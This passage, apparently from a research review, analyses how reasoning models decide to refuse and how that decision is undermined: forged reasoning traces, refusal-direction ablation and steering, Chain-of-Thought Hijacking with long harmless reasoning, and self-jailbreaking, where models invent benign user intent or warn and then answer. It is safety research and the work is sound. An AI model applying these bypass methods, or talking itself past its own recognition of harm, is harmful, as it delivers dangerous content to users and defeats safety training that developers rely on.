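Of these explanations, the difference in style seems the most likely to have mattered, because rewording alone made Ye and colleagues' attack 51 points less successful. Researchers could test this on gpt-oss-20b by writing claims of permission and work on the task in both the real and the summarised style, then measuring CoTness for all four combinations. If task material succeeded even with low CoTness, H-CoT would need a separate explanation.

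### Attempts to make the boundaries firmer

Developers already train models to rank instructions by role, so that the system's take priority over the user's. Ye and colleagues review evidence that this training often fails, including work from 2025 in which models learned a shortcut based on the text's position. They saw a similar pattern when they used probes on gpt-oss-20b. When they moved the genuine system prompt to the hundredth token of a scrambled conversation, it scored only 5% as system text, while unlabelled text near the beginning scored close to 100%.

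Other researchers have tried marking every token with its role inside the model, so that the signal doesn't fade with distance from a label. This makes the correct role easier to find, but the model can still rely on style, which matches the label in nearly all ordinary text. To prevent this, training would also have to include text whose style conflicts with its label. Ye and colleagues propose using role probes to check whether such methods change how a model represents roles or only teach it to recognise more attacks.

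By June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the leading closed models mostly resisted CoT Forgery. The models appeared to do this by detecting that a passage didn't sound like their own thinking. Because this defence relies on style, a closer imitation might get past it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models had more trouble detecting inserted text that imitated their own responses.

Ye and colleagues also worry that a model trained to distrust reasoning-like text will become less likely to act on its real reasoning. The trace would then be a poorer guide to what the model is about to do. They have not measured this effect, and the training could also help, since a model that re-examines its own conclusions might reject a bad one that it reached without an attacker's influence.

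## How a refusal forms during reasoning, and whether longer reasoning protects it

A chat model that doesn't reason has to either refuse or comply within the first few words of its answer. A reasoning model may write hundreds of words of reasoning first, so a refusal could form before, during or after the reasoning. If the decision always came before the reasoning, an attacker would gain little by tampering with the reasoning.

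### One prompt, several traces

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) measured how much outcomes varied to find where four open models decide whether to refuse. They collected 1,946 prompts from five test sets, some plainly harmful and some borderline. For this measurement they added 500 borderline prompts because gpt-oss-20b refused so many of the originals. Each model wrote five separate reasoning traces per prompt and five answers per trace. An automated judge scored each answer on StrongREJECT, from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

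If the trace made no difference, the scores should vary about as much after one fixed trace as they do across all the traces. Suppose a model writes two traces for a prompt. Every answer after one trace scores 0, and every answer after the other scores 1. The standard deviation of all the scores together is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12(0-0.5)^2+\tfrac12(1-0.5)^2}=0.5,$$

but within either trace it is 0. All the variation comes from which trace the model happened to write.

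The table gives the average score for each model, then the average standard deviation before and after fixing the trace:

| Model | Average score | Prompt fixed | Prompt and trace fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this drop comes from how the figure is calculated. Suppose a model gives five answers from each of five reasoning traces, refusing 24 times and complying once by chance. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is about 0.20. Within traces, it is 0.40 for the trace with the one compliant answer and 0 for the other four, which averages 0.08. The figure falls by more than half even though the trace had no influence, so the halving on the two DeepSeek models is weaker evidence than it looks.

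But arithmetic doesn't explain the fifteenfold drop on gpt-oss-20b or the results on some individual prompts. For a request about identity theft, the five traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B led to average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the ten answers that followed each trace all scored the same. On prompts like this one, the model hadn't decided whether to refuse before it started to reason.

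### How much the opening sentence settles

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in a reasoning trace the outcome is decided. They cut traces off after each sentence and had the model write the rest ten times from every cut. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because different traces for the same prompt led to opposite outcomes. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcomes mostly stopped varying within the first few sentences, often after just one. On gpt-oss-20b, the variation shrank more gradually over the whole trace.

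In the bookshop example, the assistant's trace might open with the remark that someone is asking how the novel ends, or that the assistant is trying to work out how it ends. The two remarks have nearly the same content. The team started the Llama-based model's trace with sentences of each kind about identity theft. The 15 completions that followed the first kind averaged 0.00, and the 15 that followed the second averaged 0.98. With the same sentences, the Qwen-based model's averages were 0.13 and 1.00.

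Yamaguchi and colleagues describe such openings as very similar in meaning, but most of their published examples differ in whether they report somebody else's request or take up the task as the model's own. The first kind usually led to refusal, while the second more often led to compliance. Smaller changes in wording also had an effect. For a request about stealing personal information, two openings that both took up the task and differed by only a word or two averaged 0.48 and 0.86.

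Both models learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, so they may have picked up the same links between certain openings and certain outcomes. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation can produce reasoning that looks like deliberation but doesn't fully work as deliberation. By contrast, gpt-oss-20b went through reinforcement learning and explicit safety training. It is also larger, so the comparison can't show that training caused the difference. Because the team selected prompts on which the trace mattered most, we can't estimate from the results how often a single sentence decides the outcome on ordinary requests.

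### The refusal direction

A model's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024, Arditi and others found that refusal in chat models without reasoning depended largely on a single direction in that space. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, looked for the same thing in a reasoning model. They recorded its activations at the end of 100 harmful requests that it refused and 100 harmless ones, averaged each set, and subtracted:

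$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The result, $r$, is the refusal direction. Researchers can use it in two ways. In steering, they add a multiple of it to the activations $x$ while the model runs:

$$x'=x+\alpha r.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards refusal and a negative one towards compliance. In ablation, they remove whatever part of the activations lies along the direction. If $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, then

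$$x'=x-(\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r.$$

With only two dimensions, $x=(3,4)$ and $\hat r=(1,0)$, ablation would leave $(0,4)$.

Zhao and colleagues found that ablating the direction in Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, while adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. Yamaguchi and colleagues found a weaker effect. Ablation increased compliance with harmful requests in all four of their models, but less reliably than in chat models without reasoning, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%. Refusal seems harder to separate from general ability in these models.

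A "refusal direction" found by comparing refused harmful requests with harmless ones may capture the recognition of harm as well as the decision to refuse. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that models encode the two separately. Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing requests that a model refused with requests that it answered, all from the same harmful and borderline set.

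### What the trace stores

Steering made it possible to test how much of a refusal is in the trace and how much is in the activations. Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 100 harmful requests, all of which it refused under normal conditions. They then combined steering towards compliance with different treatments of the trace:

| Steering | Trace | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
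| None | Original | 0% |
| Towards compliance | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Towards compliance | Removed | 70% |
| Towards compliance | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| None | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

With the original reasoning trace in context, steering reversed only 39% of the refusals. The model had already concluded in that trace that it should refuse, and the trace was still in context when it wrote the answer. Without the trace, steering worked much more often. It worked best when the model wrote a new trace under steering, because the new reasoning also supported compliance.

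The last row is the most direct evidence that a trace can store a decision. The experiment left the activations alone and only replaced the model's own trace with one from the steered run. This reversed almost half of the refusals. The other refusals held, so the model draws not only on the trace but also on the request, which is still in its input.

If a reasoning trace holds part of the decision whether to refuse, role confusion may work because text that the model mistakes for its own reasoning can shift that decision. This would also explain why such text can fail, since the request is still in the context and can prompt a refusal.

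The experiment did not include a control run with the trace removed but without steering, so some of the 70% might come from taking away reasoning that the model normally relies on. When checked against 50 answers labelled by hand, the classifier that sorted answers into refusals and compliance correctly identified 84% of the refusals and 88% of the compliant answers. Errors of that size could change each percentage noticeably, but they are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 39% to 94%.

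The choice of model matters more, because Yang and colleagues tested only one, and Yamaguchi and colleagues had found that its outcomes depended heavily on the opening sentence. A model whose decision forms more gradually might store it differently.

### Teaching a model to reason about the rules

If the trace helps to decide whether a model refuses, developers can try to improve refusals by improving the trace. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for its o-series reasoning models. In older methods, developers used written safety rules to label or rank example answers, and the model had to infer the rules from the examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers:

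1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. They give a model safety-related prompts together with the relevant rules, and it writes traces and answers that refer to those rules.
3. A second model, which can see the rules, filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the rules from the prompts.
4. They fine-tune the reasoning model on what is left, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them.
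5. They apply reinforcement learning, with the second model rewarding answers that follow the rules.

In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for untraceable payment methods and tells o1 not to print the decoded message. In its trace, o1 decodes the request, identifies the user's attempt to trick it, goes through the policy and refuses. A keyword filter on the prompt would have missed the encoded request.

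OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing jailbreaks and at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. Improving on both matters because a model can refuse more jailbreaks just by refusing more of everything. But o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much reasoning about rules contributed.

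Smaller models can learn the style of this reasoning without becoming reliably safe. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on safety reasoning from seven larger ones. When they sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had first received an unsafe answer received safe ones more than half the time. This fits the idea that whether a model refuses depends on which reasoning trace it happens to write.

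Pathmanathan and Huang also found that the unsafe answers were closer to what the small model would have produced before the safety training, which had evidently added a new way of responding without fully replacing the old one. They measured closeness at each token as the divergence between the trained model's predictions and the original model's, averaged over the text. Comparing the two models' activations separated safe from unsafe answers more clearly. By taking eight answers and keeping the one whose activations were least like the original model's, they cut attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% across three test sets. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by 8% and 11%.

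### The case for thinking longer

Deliberative alignment depends on the content of the reasoning. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied whether the amount of reasoning also matters. They varied how much computing o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, used to reason before answering. They gave the models no extra training against the attacks.

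Many of the tests used unambiguous rules. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore anything inside a marked block of text, while the attacker used that block to try to make it answer 42. More reasoning eventually reduced the attacker's success rate to nearly zero in many of these tests, though stronger attacks took more reasoning to defeat. In a few cases the success rate rose at first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

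To test jailbreaks, the team combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known techniques and scored the worst tenth of the answers to each request. This approximates an attacker who already knows which techniques work best. By this measure, the models became safer almost steadily as they reasoned more.

They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. Prompts that succeeded at one level were then tried at the others:

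| | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

An attacker needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. The number of attempts barely differed among the three middle levels, and prompts that had succeeded at other levels still worked about a fifth of the time at the highest. Each level had only 20 successful prompts, so small differences between levels mean little.

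The benefit of longer reasoning largely disappeared when an automated attacker could reword harmful requests freely. The attacker worked much like PAIR, with up to 25 attempts per request, and usually succeeded within a few, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules. The attacker often removed the obviously harmful purpose and asked for general information that OpenAI's policy allowed, but the judge compared the answer with the original request and still counted it as harmful. If so, the model had applied its policy correctly in these cases, and more reasoning would not have changed the answer.

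That explanation is reasonable for some of the published examples, but it is also convenient. A person who gets useful harmful information from a series of innocent-looking questions has succeeded, whatever the policy says about each question. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and its policy to the law, and say they tested only the judge, but a jailbreak can exploit either the model or the policy.

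### When the extra reasoning is about something else

Zhao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning length. They first gave s1-32B, an open reasoning model, 100 HarmBench requests under three conditions. It complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning down to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. The 95% Wilson intervals for the three rates don't overlap, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

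However, the prompt changed along with the length of the reasoning. A prompt that encourages long step-by-step reasoning may also encourage a thorough answer, which alone could raise compliance. A cleaner comparison would extend the reasoning trace without changing the prompt.

Their attack, Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, gets a model to do a great deal of harmless reasoning before it deals with the harmful request. It had succeeded on at least 94% of requests against four commercial models. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues turned to Qwen3-14B and measured how far its activations pointed along the refusal direction at the last token of the input:

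$$\mathcal R=h_{\text{last}}\cdot \hat r.$$

A higher $\mathcal R$ means a stronger refusal signal. The researchers placed between about 1,000 and 47,000 tokens of harmless reasoning in the model's context. For harmful requests, the signal weakened as the reasoning grew longer, mainly in the later layers, an effect they call refusal dilution. For harmless requests, the signal hardly changed.

They explain it by attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Their idea is that harmful words strengthen the refusal signal and harmless words weaken it, so a long stretch of harmless text drowns out a short request. As a test, they compared the attention on the words of the harmful request, $H$, with the attention on the words of the harmless task in the same prompt, $P$:

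$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\sum_{t\in H}\alpha_t}{\sum_{t\in P}\alpha_t}.$$

The ratio fell as the trace grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, most clearly in layers 15 to 35 of the model's 40.

This result supports their account only in part, because simple dilution would not change the ratio. Within one attention head, the weight on token $t$ is

$$\alpha_t=\frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_t$ measures how relevant the token is to the current step. Extra reasoning tokens make the bottom of this fraction larger for every word in the prompt alike, so they cancel out when one group of words is divided by another. For the ratio to fall, the harmful request must have become less relevant to the model compared with the harmless task. That looks more like a change of subject than a crowd of extra words. After thousands of tokens on a puzzle, the model is paying attention to the puzzle.

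The team also disabled six of the attention heads that had shown this pattern most strongly. This weakened the refusal signal more than disabling six random heads did, which suggests that these heads help produce it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning's length from that of its subject, though, because all the added reasoning was about the harmless task. Equally long reasoning about the request itself might have kept the signal strong.

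A later study, *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026), measured attention to harmful words in both the prompt and the reasoning trace during 100 jailbreak attempts on Qwen3-8B. In the 42 attempts that succeeded, attention to harmful words was lower in the prompt and higher in the trace than in the attempts that failed. The lower attention in the prompt agrees with Zhao and colleagues. The higher attention in the trace may be a consequence of compliance, since a model working on a harmful task has to refer to it.

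Zhao and colleagues also tried their attack on GPT-5-mini at three settings of reasoning effort. Out of 50 requests at each setting, it succeeded on 36 (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low effort and 34 (68%) at high effort. These differences are small enough that they are probably due to chance. The results are evidence against a large benefit from high effort under this attack, but they don't support the idea that more effort is harmful. OpenAI's effort setting also may not closely control the length of the reasoning trace.

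### Less thought can be safer, and so can more

Removing the reasoning made s1-32B safer, and it did the same for a family of DeepSeek models. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and six smaller models trained on its reasoning. They forced the models to skip reasoning, to reason only very briefly, or to continue past the point where they would have stopped. In the last condition, they kept the reasoning from ending until the model had reached a stopping point ten times or had written 10,000 tokens, sometimes adding a word that prompted it to reconsider.

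The models answered most safely when they skipped the reasoning trace, but all three conditions, including the one with extra reasoning, were safer than the models' normal behaviour. If length by itself weakened refusal, forcing the models to keep reasoning should have made them less safe. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning gave the models a chance to reflect on unsafe steps they had already taken.

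Their comparison of traces with answers helps to explain why skipping the trace worked. A safety classifier labelled each part separately:

| | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trace, safe answer | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Safe trace, unsafe answer | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe trace, safe answer | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Unsafe trace, unsafe answer | 34.8% | 36.5% |

On StrongREJECT, an unsafe trace led to an unsafe answer 61% of the time ($34.8/57.2$), compared with 4% for a safe trace ($1.7/42.8$). On WildJailbreak, the figures were 82% and 12%. More than half of the traces on StrongREJECT were unsafe, so these models often failed during the reasoning, and the problem went away when the reasoning was removed.

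This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that removing the trace made a model from the same family easier to steer into compliance. But they had chosen only requests that the model refused, so the traces they removed supported refusal. Jiang and colleagues removed traces of every kind, many of which would have led to harmful answers. Removing a model's reasoning can therefore make it safer or less safe, depending on whether that reasoning would have led to a harmful answer or a refusal.

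Jiang and colleagues also observed that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones. This is weak evidence against long reasoning, because refusing takes fewer words than giving instructions. Zaremba and colleagues found stronger evidence. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model used the most computation than in typical cases. They think the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops, and warn that attackers could cause this deliberately. The most confusing attacks may also both prolong the reasoning and succeed more often, without the longer reasoning causing the success.

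### Fewer successes, worse answers

A success rate leaves out how harmful the successful answers are. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, argue that reasoning pushes these two quantities in opposite directions. They define the harmfulness of a text $T$ that covers $K$ topics as

$$H(T)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(P_k)\,h(P_k),$$

where $f$ is how dangerous topic $P_k$ is and $h$ is how much detail the text gives about it. The expected harm from a jailbreak prompt is then

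$$\text{expected harm}=V\times(\text{average harm when the model gets it wrong}),$$

where $V$ is the share of the content the model considers safe to produce that people would consider dangerous. Lu and colleagues argue that reasoning lowers $V$, because the model has more chances to notice a problem, but raises the level of detail. Suppose that reasoning cuts $V$ from 40% to 30% while the average harm rises from 2 to 3. Expected harm goes up, from 0.8 to 0.9.

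The theory's argument that reasoning lowers $V$ assumes most of its conclusion. The proof allows each reasoning step to move content from "safe" to "dangerous" but never the other way. In practice, reasoning models sometimes reclassify dangerous content as safe and then answer, even without an attacker.

Lu and colleagues used four attacks to compare three reasoning models with similar models that don't reason. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the reasoning model answered a smaller share of the jailbreak prompts. With one older attack, for example, o1 answered 59% and GPT-4o answered 69%. Most of the gaps were modest, and with the team's own attack both models answered nearly all the prompts.

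To compare the harm in the answers, they showed judges pairs of responses from the two kinds of model and calculated

$$\frac{\text{wins}+0.5\,\text{draws}}{\text{losses}+0.5\,\text{draws}},$$

where a win means that the reasoning model's response was more harmful and more specific. For o1 against GPT-4o, human judges gave a ratio of 1.73, which means that o1's response was the more harmful one about 63% of the time if draws count as half. Three AI judges gave ratios between 1.12 and 1.46. For the other two pairs of models, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and one was 0.77.

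A more conventional score from the same experiment gave the opposite result. When GPT-4 rated each response on its own from 1 to 5, o1 averaged 4.57 and GPT-4o averaged 4.75. Refusals can't explain the difference, since o1 answered 99.4% of the prompts. Support for the claim that reasoning makes successful jailbreaks more harmful therefore depends on how one measures harm. The claim is plausible, and the human judges support it for o1, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that reasoning models answer somewhat fewer jailbreak prompts.

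### Where each side is right

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, come closest to testing both sides with one method. They limited or extended the reasoning traces of 12 open models to between 100 and 16,000 tokens, without changing the prompt. The effect depended on the kind of attack. With longer reasoning, QwQ-32B went from resisting about 35% of prompt injections to resisting about 75%. Longer reasoning made almost no difference on plainly harmful requests; Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of them at every length.

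The prompts in the injection test explicitly told the model to ignore other instructions, so extra reasoning gave it more chance to notice and apply a clear rule. A harmful request comes with no such rule, so the model has to judge what is acceptable. Zaremba and colleagues had found the same contrast between clear and unclear rules in OpenAI's models. The optimists are therefore right that longer reasoning helps when the model knows a clear rule and the difficulty lies in applying it to an unusual input.

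Longer reasoning also helps when the model has to work out that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, a 2026 study of harmful goals split into fragments across a long text, found that more reasoning effort improved refusal, particularly with longer texts and more complex chains of inference, but did not close the safety gap. Some reasoning is necessary in these cases because the model has to piece the goal together before it can refuse it.

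*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning improved robustness most in models that were already robust, for instance because their developers had trained them on attacks. Reasoning can bring out a model's existing safety training but can't replace missing training, which could explain part of the disagreement between OpenAI's results and those on s1-32B.

The pessimistic side is right when the extra reasoning is about something other than the request, as in Zhao and colleagues' attack. It is also right when the trace itself can do harm. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests and counted a failure whenever unsafe material appeared anywhere in the reasoning, even if the final answer was safe. Every model they tested now tended to get worse as its trace grew. On harmful requests, the share of safe results fell by 20% to 40%. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of being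 unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe token in a trace of length $L$ is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p=0.0001$, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. It would rise with length for any text, so the increase doesn't show that reasoning corrupts the answer. The increase does matter to a company that displays its models' traces, because a user can read the harmful part and ignore the refusal that follows.

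No one has yet run the experiment that would best show whether the length of a model's reasoning or its subject weakens refusal. Researchers could give one model reasoning traces of equal length before a harmful request, some about the request and the relevant rules and others about an unrelated puzzle, and measure both the refusal signal and the final answers. If only the puzzle traces weakened refusal, developers could keep long reasoning and train models to return to the request before answering. If both kinds of trace did, developers would have a reason to limit the length of reasoning.

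## Reasoning models that talk themselves out of refusing without an attacker

A reasoning model can answer a harmful request even when the user does not try to jailbreak the model. In October 2025 Yong and Bach reported that open models trained on mathematics or code answered most of a set of harmful requests, although the chat models they were built from had refused nearly all of them. In the reasoning traces, the trained models often noted that a request was harmful and then gave an excuse for answering it. It is harder to establish whether the excuse causes the model to answer, and experiments from 2026 suggest that it often does not.

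### Refusals after training on mathematics and code

Yong and Bach gave the 313 StrongREJECT questions to nine reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and to chat models for comparison. The chat models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the questions, while the reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%. Some of the reasoning models were trained on worked solutions, some with reinforcement learning, and one with both, so no single training method explains the difference.

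Fine-tuning on only about 1,000 worked problems in science, mathematics and puzzles was enough for the s1.1 models, which are built on Qwen2.5 chat models, to start talking themselves out of refusing. Yong and Bach searched that data for common excuse phrases, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none. The models presumably learned these excuses earlier, from the human writing in their pretraining data.

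The s1.1 models also give the cleanest comparison, because they started from the chat models they are compared with. Nvidia's Nemotron model is compared with a Qwen chat model, but its developers built it on one of DeepSeek's distilled models, which already reasoned. For DeepSeek's own distilled models, the paper names only "Qwen" and "Llama-3.1" as the starting points. If the versions used had never learned to refuse, reasoning training could not have removed their refusals.

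A GPT-5 judge rated each answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as a success for the request, even if the answer was mostly unhelpful with one useful detail. This low threshold probably raised the success rates somewhat, but it can't explain them on s1.1-7B. In the self-jailbreaking cases that Yong and Bach studied closely on that model, about 90% of the answers scored 3, meaning they gave an accurate outline with some specific details.

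Some reasoning models do better on plain requests. Mao and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on the same questions and reported attack success rates of 12% to 14%. They used a different judge, but the gap is large. Reasoning training can remove refusals, but how much it removes depends heavily on what else the developer does.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) independently compared open reasoning models with similar chat models. On a set of adversarial prompts, a safety score fell from 80% for the chat models to 20% for models distilled from a stronger reasoning model. Models fine-tuned on reasoning traces also refused 83% of harmless questions about ethics, up from 0.5%, so the training seems to have made models worse at deciding both what to answer and what to refuse. Because the study scored only final answers,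 its results support the claim that reasoning training damages refusal, but not that self-persuasion is how it happens.

### The excuses in the traces

Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to find self-jailbreaking sentences, in which a model argues its way towards answering. They tested it on 250 traces that they had labelled by hand. Of the traces GPT-5 flagged, 93.9% contained such a sentence, and it flagged 93.0% of the traces that did. Across the nine models, between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers followed a trace with at least one self-jailbreaking sentence, which leaves 40% to 80% that need another explanation.

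They then sorted 100 of these traces, from five models, into six kinds of excuse. The bookshop assistant, asked for the ending of a detective novel, could use any of them:

| Excuse | What the assistant might suppose |
|---|---|
| Benign intent | The customer has already read the book |
| Hypothetical situation | The customer doesn't want a real answer, only a possible one |
| Positive outcome | Knowing the ending would help the customer choose a gift |
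| Legal exception | The rule doesn't cover novels this old |
| Education | The customer is studying how detective plots work |
| Fiction | The customer is writing a story about a bookshop |

In each case the model invents a fact the user never mentioned. The most common inventions included benign intent, hypothetical situations and positive outcomes, though the mix differed between models. These excuses resemble the stories that human attackers tell chatbots, and they work in the same way. When Yong and Bach added self-jailbreaking sentences from s1.1-7B to harmful prompts, the prompts got past refusals in the original Qwen chat model and in other companies' models.

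*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer classification, labelling 56,931 sentences from 1,018 harmful traces by four open models. Its 16 labels include assigning the user a benign motive, recasting a request as permissible, and recognising the need to refuse but carrying on. About 69% of the sentences moved the model towards harm, and only 8.5% resisted it. These shares don't indicate how often a plain request produces a harmful trace, because the study selected traces that were at least partly harmful and some of the prompts were disguised attacks.

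The labels in their scheme also depend partly on the outcome, as all such labels do, so they can't serve as evidence of what caused it. When a model writes that an activity is illegal, the sentence counts as acknowledging a risk if the model then refuses, but as a token gesture towards safety if it answers.

### Did the models still recognise the harm?

Training on one task can make a model worse at another, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. If the reasoning models had forgotten which requests were harmful, their reasoning would not need to include excuses for answering them. Yong and Bach give two arguments against forgetting as the reason the models comply.

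They found that in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning model correctly stated in its trace that the request was harmful or illegal. The share is high partly because they instructed GPT-5 to flag sentences only where the reasoning model clearly understood the harm.

They also added a question to each StrongREJECT prompt, asking whether the request was safe or unsafe. Reasoning models from three families answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. However, every prompt in the set is harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. The question also directs the model's attention to safety, which an ordinary request does not. The result makes it unlikely that the models have completely forgotten how to recognize harmful requests, but they may not use that ability when answering. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026)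 is consistent with this, since light fine-tuning reduced harmful answers from several open reasoning models to nearly zero on two test sets.

### Regenerating a single sentence

To study how a self-jailbreaking sentence affects a model internally, Yong and Bach built measures of the model's inclination to comply and of how harmful it perceives a request to be. They gave the Qwen chat model 100 risky-sounding questions under pairs of opposite instructions. For pairs such as "always help" and "always decline", the difference between the average activations under the two instructions gave a compliance direction. Pairs that told the model to treat every request as harmful or every request as harmless gave a direction for perceived harmfulness. The two directions were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

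For activations $h_l$ at layer $l$ and a direction $v_l$ at that layer, the score is

$$\text{score}_l=\frac{\langle h_l,v_l\rangle}{\lVert V\rVert},$$

where $V$ joins the directions from all the layers into one long vector. Dividing by its length puts the layers on a common scale. The score has no natural unit, so only comparisons between scores mean anything.

The test used 102 hand-labelled cases of self-jailbreaking and went as follows:

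1. s1.1-7B writes its trace until GPT-5 flags a sentence as self-jailbreaking.
2. The researchers pause the trace and keep everything before that sentence.
3. The model rewrites the sentence, as many times as necessary, until GPT-5 no longer flags it.
4. The researchers measure how far the original sentence and its replacement each shift the two scores.

Since the request and all the earlier reasoning stay the same, any difference must come from the sentence itself:

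| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement | −0.2 | +0.1 |

All six kinds of excuse lowered perceived harmfulness and raised compliance. Assuming benign intent lowered perceived harmfulness the most (−4.1), and supposing a hypothetical situation raised compliance the most (+4.4). Legal exceptions had the smallest effect on both.

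This experiment is well controlled, but it measures only activations. Any model that understands what it has just written should represent a request as less harmful after the words "maybe it's for a story". The researchers did not continue the trace from each version of the sentence and count the refusals, which would have tested whether the excuse changes what the user gets. A model might represent the request as less harmful for a moment and still refuse, or produce another excuse two sentences later.

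There is also some doubt about what the harmfulness score measures. When Yong and Bach computed the direction from activations during the response, s1.1-7B appeared to represent the StrongREJECT requests as safe before it began reasoning, but when they used activations during the prompt, the same requests appeared unsafe. In the trace they examined both ways, the score fell at the self-jailbreaking sentences with either method, so changes in the score are more trustworthy than its absolute level.

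### Steering the model back to refusal

The team did measure final answers in a second experiment. They steered s1.1-7B towards perceived harmfulness in every layer immediately after a self-jailbreaking sentence, then let it continue. The model refused more often as the steering got stronger. Steering away from compliance also increased refusals. In one example, the model had just supposed that the user might be curious or writing a story. With steering, it next considered that the user might be planning something illegal, and then refused.

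Strengthening the model's internal signal of harm made it refuse even with the excuse still in the trace, so an excuse doesn't commit the model to answering. Yong and Bach take this as further evidence that the excuse works by lowering perceived harmfulness. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that raising perceived harmfulness can produce a refusal. Strong enough steering might do so whatever had led the model to comply. Steering the same model by the same amount after a neutral sentence would show whether the excuse made any difference.

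### Three stages of reasoning

Also in October 2025, Mao and colleagues tried to find the stage at which reasoning goes wrong. They divided each trace into risk awareness, where the model identifies possible harm; risk analysis, where it assesses that harm; and response strategy, where it chooses how to reply. They use "self-jailbreak" to mean that the model identifies the possible harm but still gives an unsafe answer.

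They applied this to 2,000 WildJailbreak requests, using Llama Guard to judge the answers and another language model to judge whether the trace had recognised a risk. Self-jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe outputs they analysed, and for 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. Two human experts checked how 200 samples had been divided into stages and found the division correct more than 90% of the time.

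The team then sorted the self-jailbreaks by how the model had overridden its own judgement:

| Model | Warn but answer | Benign reframing | Logical fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.0% | 40.9% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 58.5% | 39.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 36.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.2% | 38.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 36.9% | 4.2% |

In the largest group, the model treats a warning as sufficient and answers anyway, without needing to invent anything about the user. The bookshop assistant, for example, would give a spoiler warning and then name the murderer. Benign reframing covers most of the excuses in Yong and Bach's list. The logical fallacies occur when contradictory rules in the prompt confuse the model, which suggests that an attacker was involved.

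### Why one estimate is 20% and another 94%

The two papers count different things:

| | Yong and Bach | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
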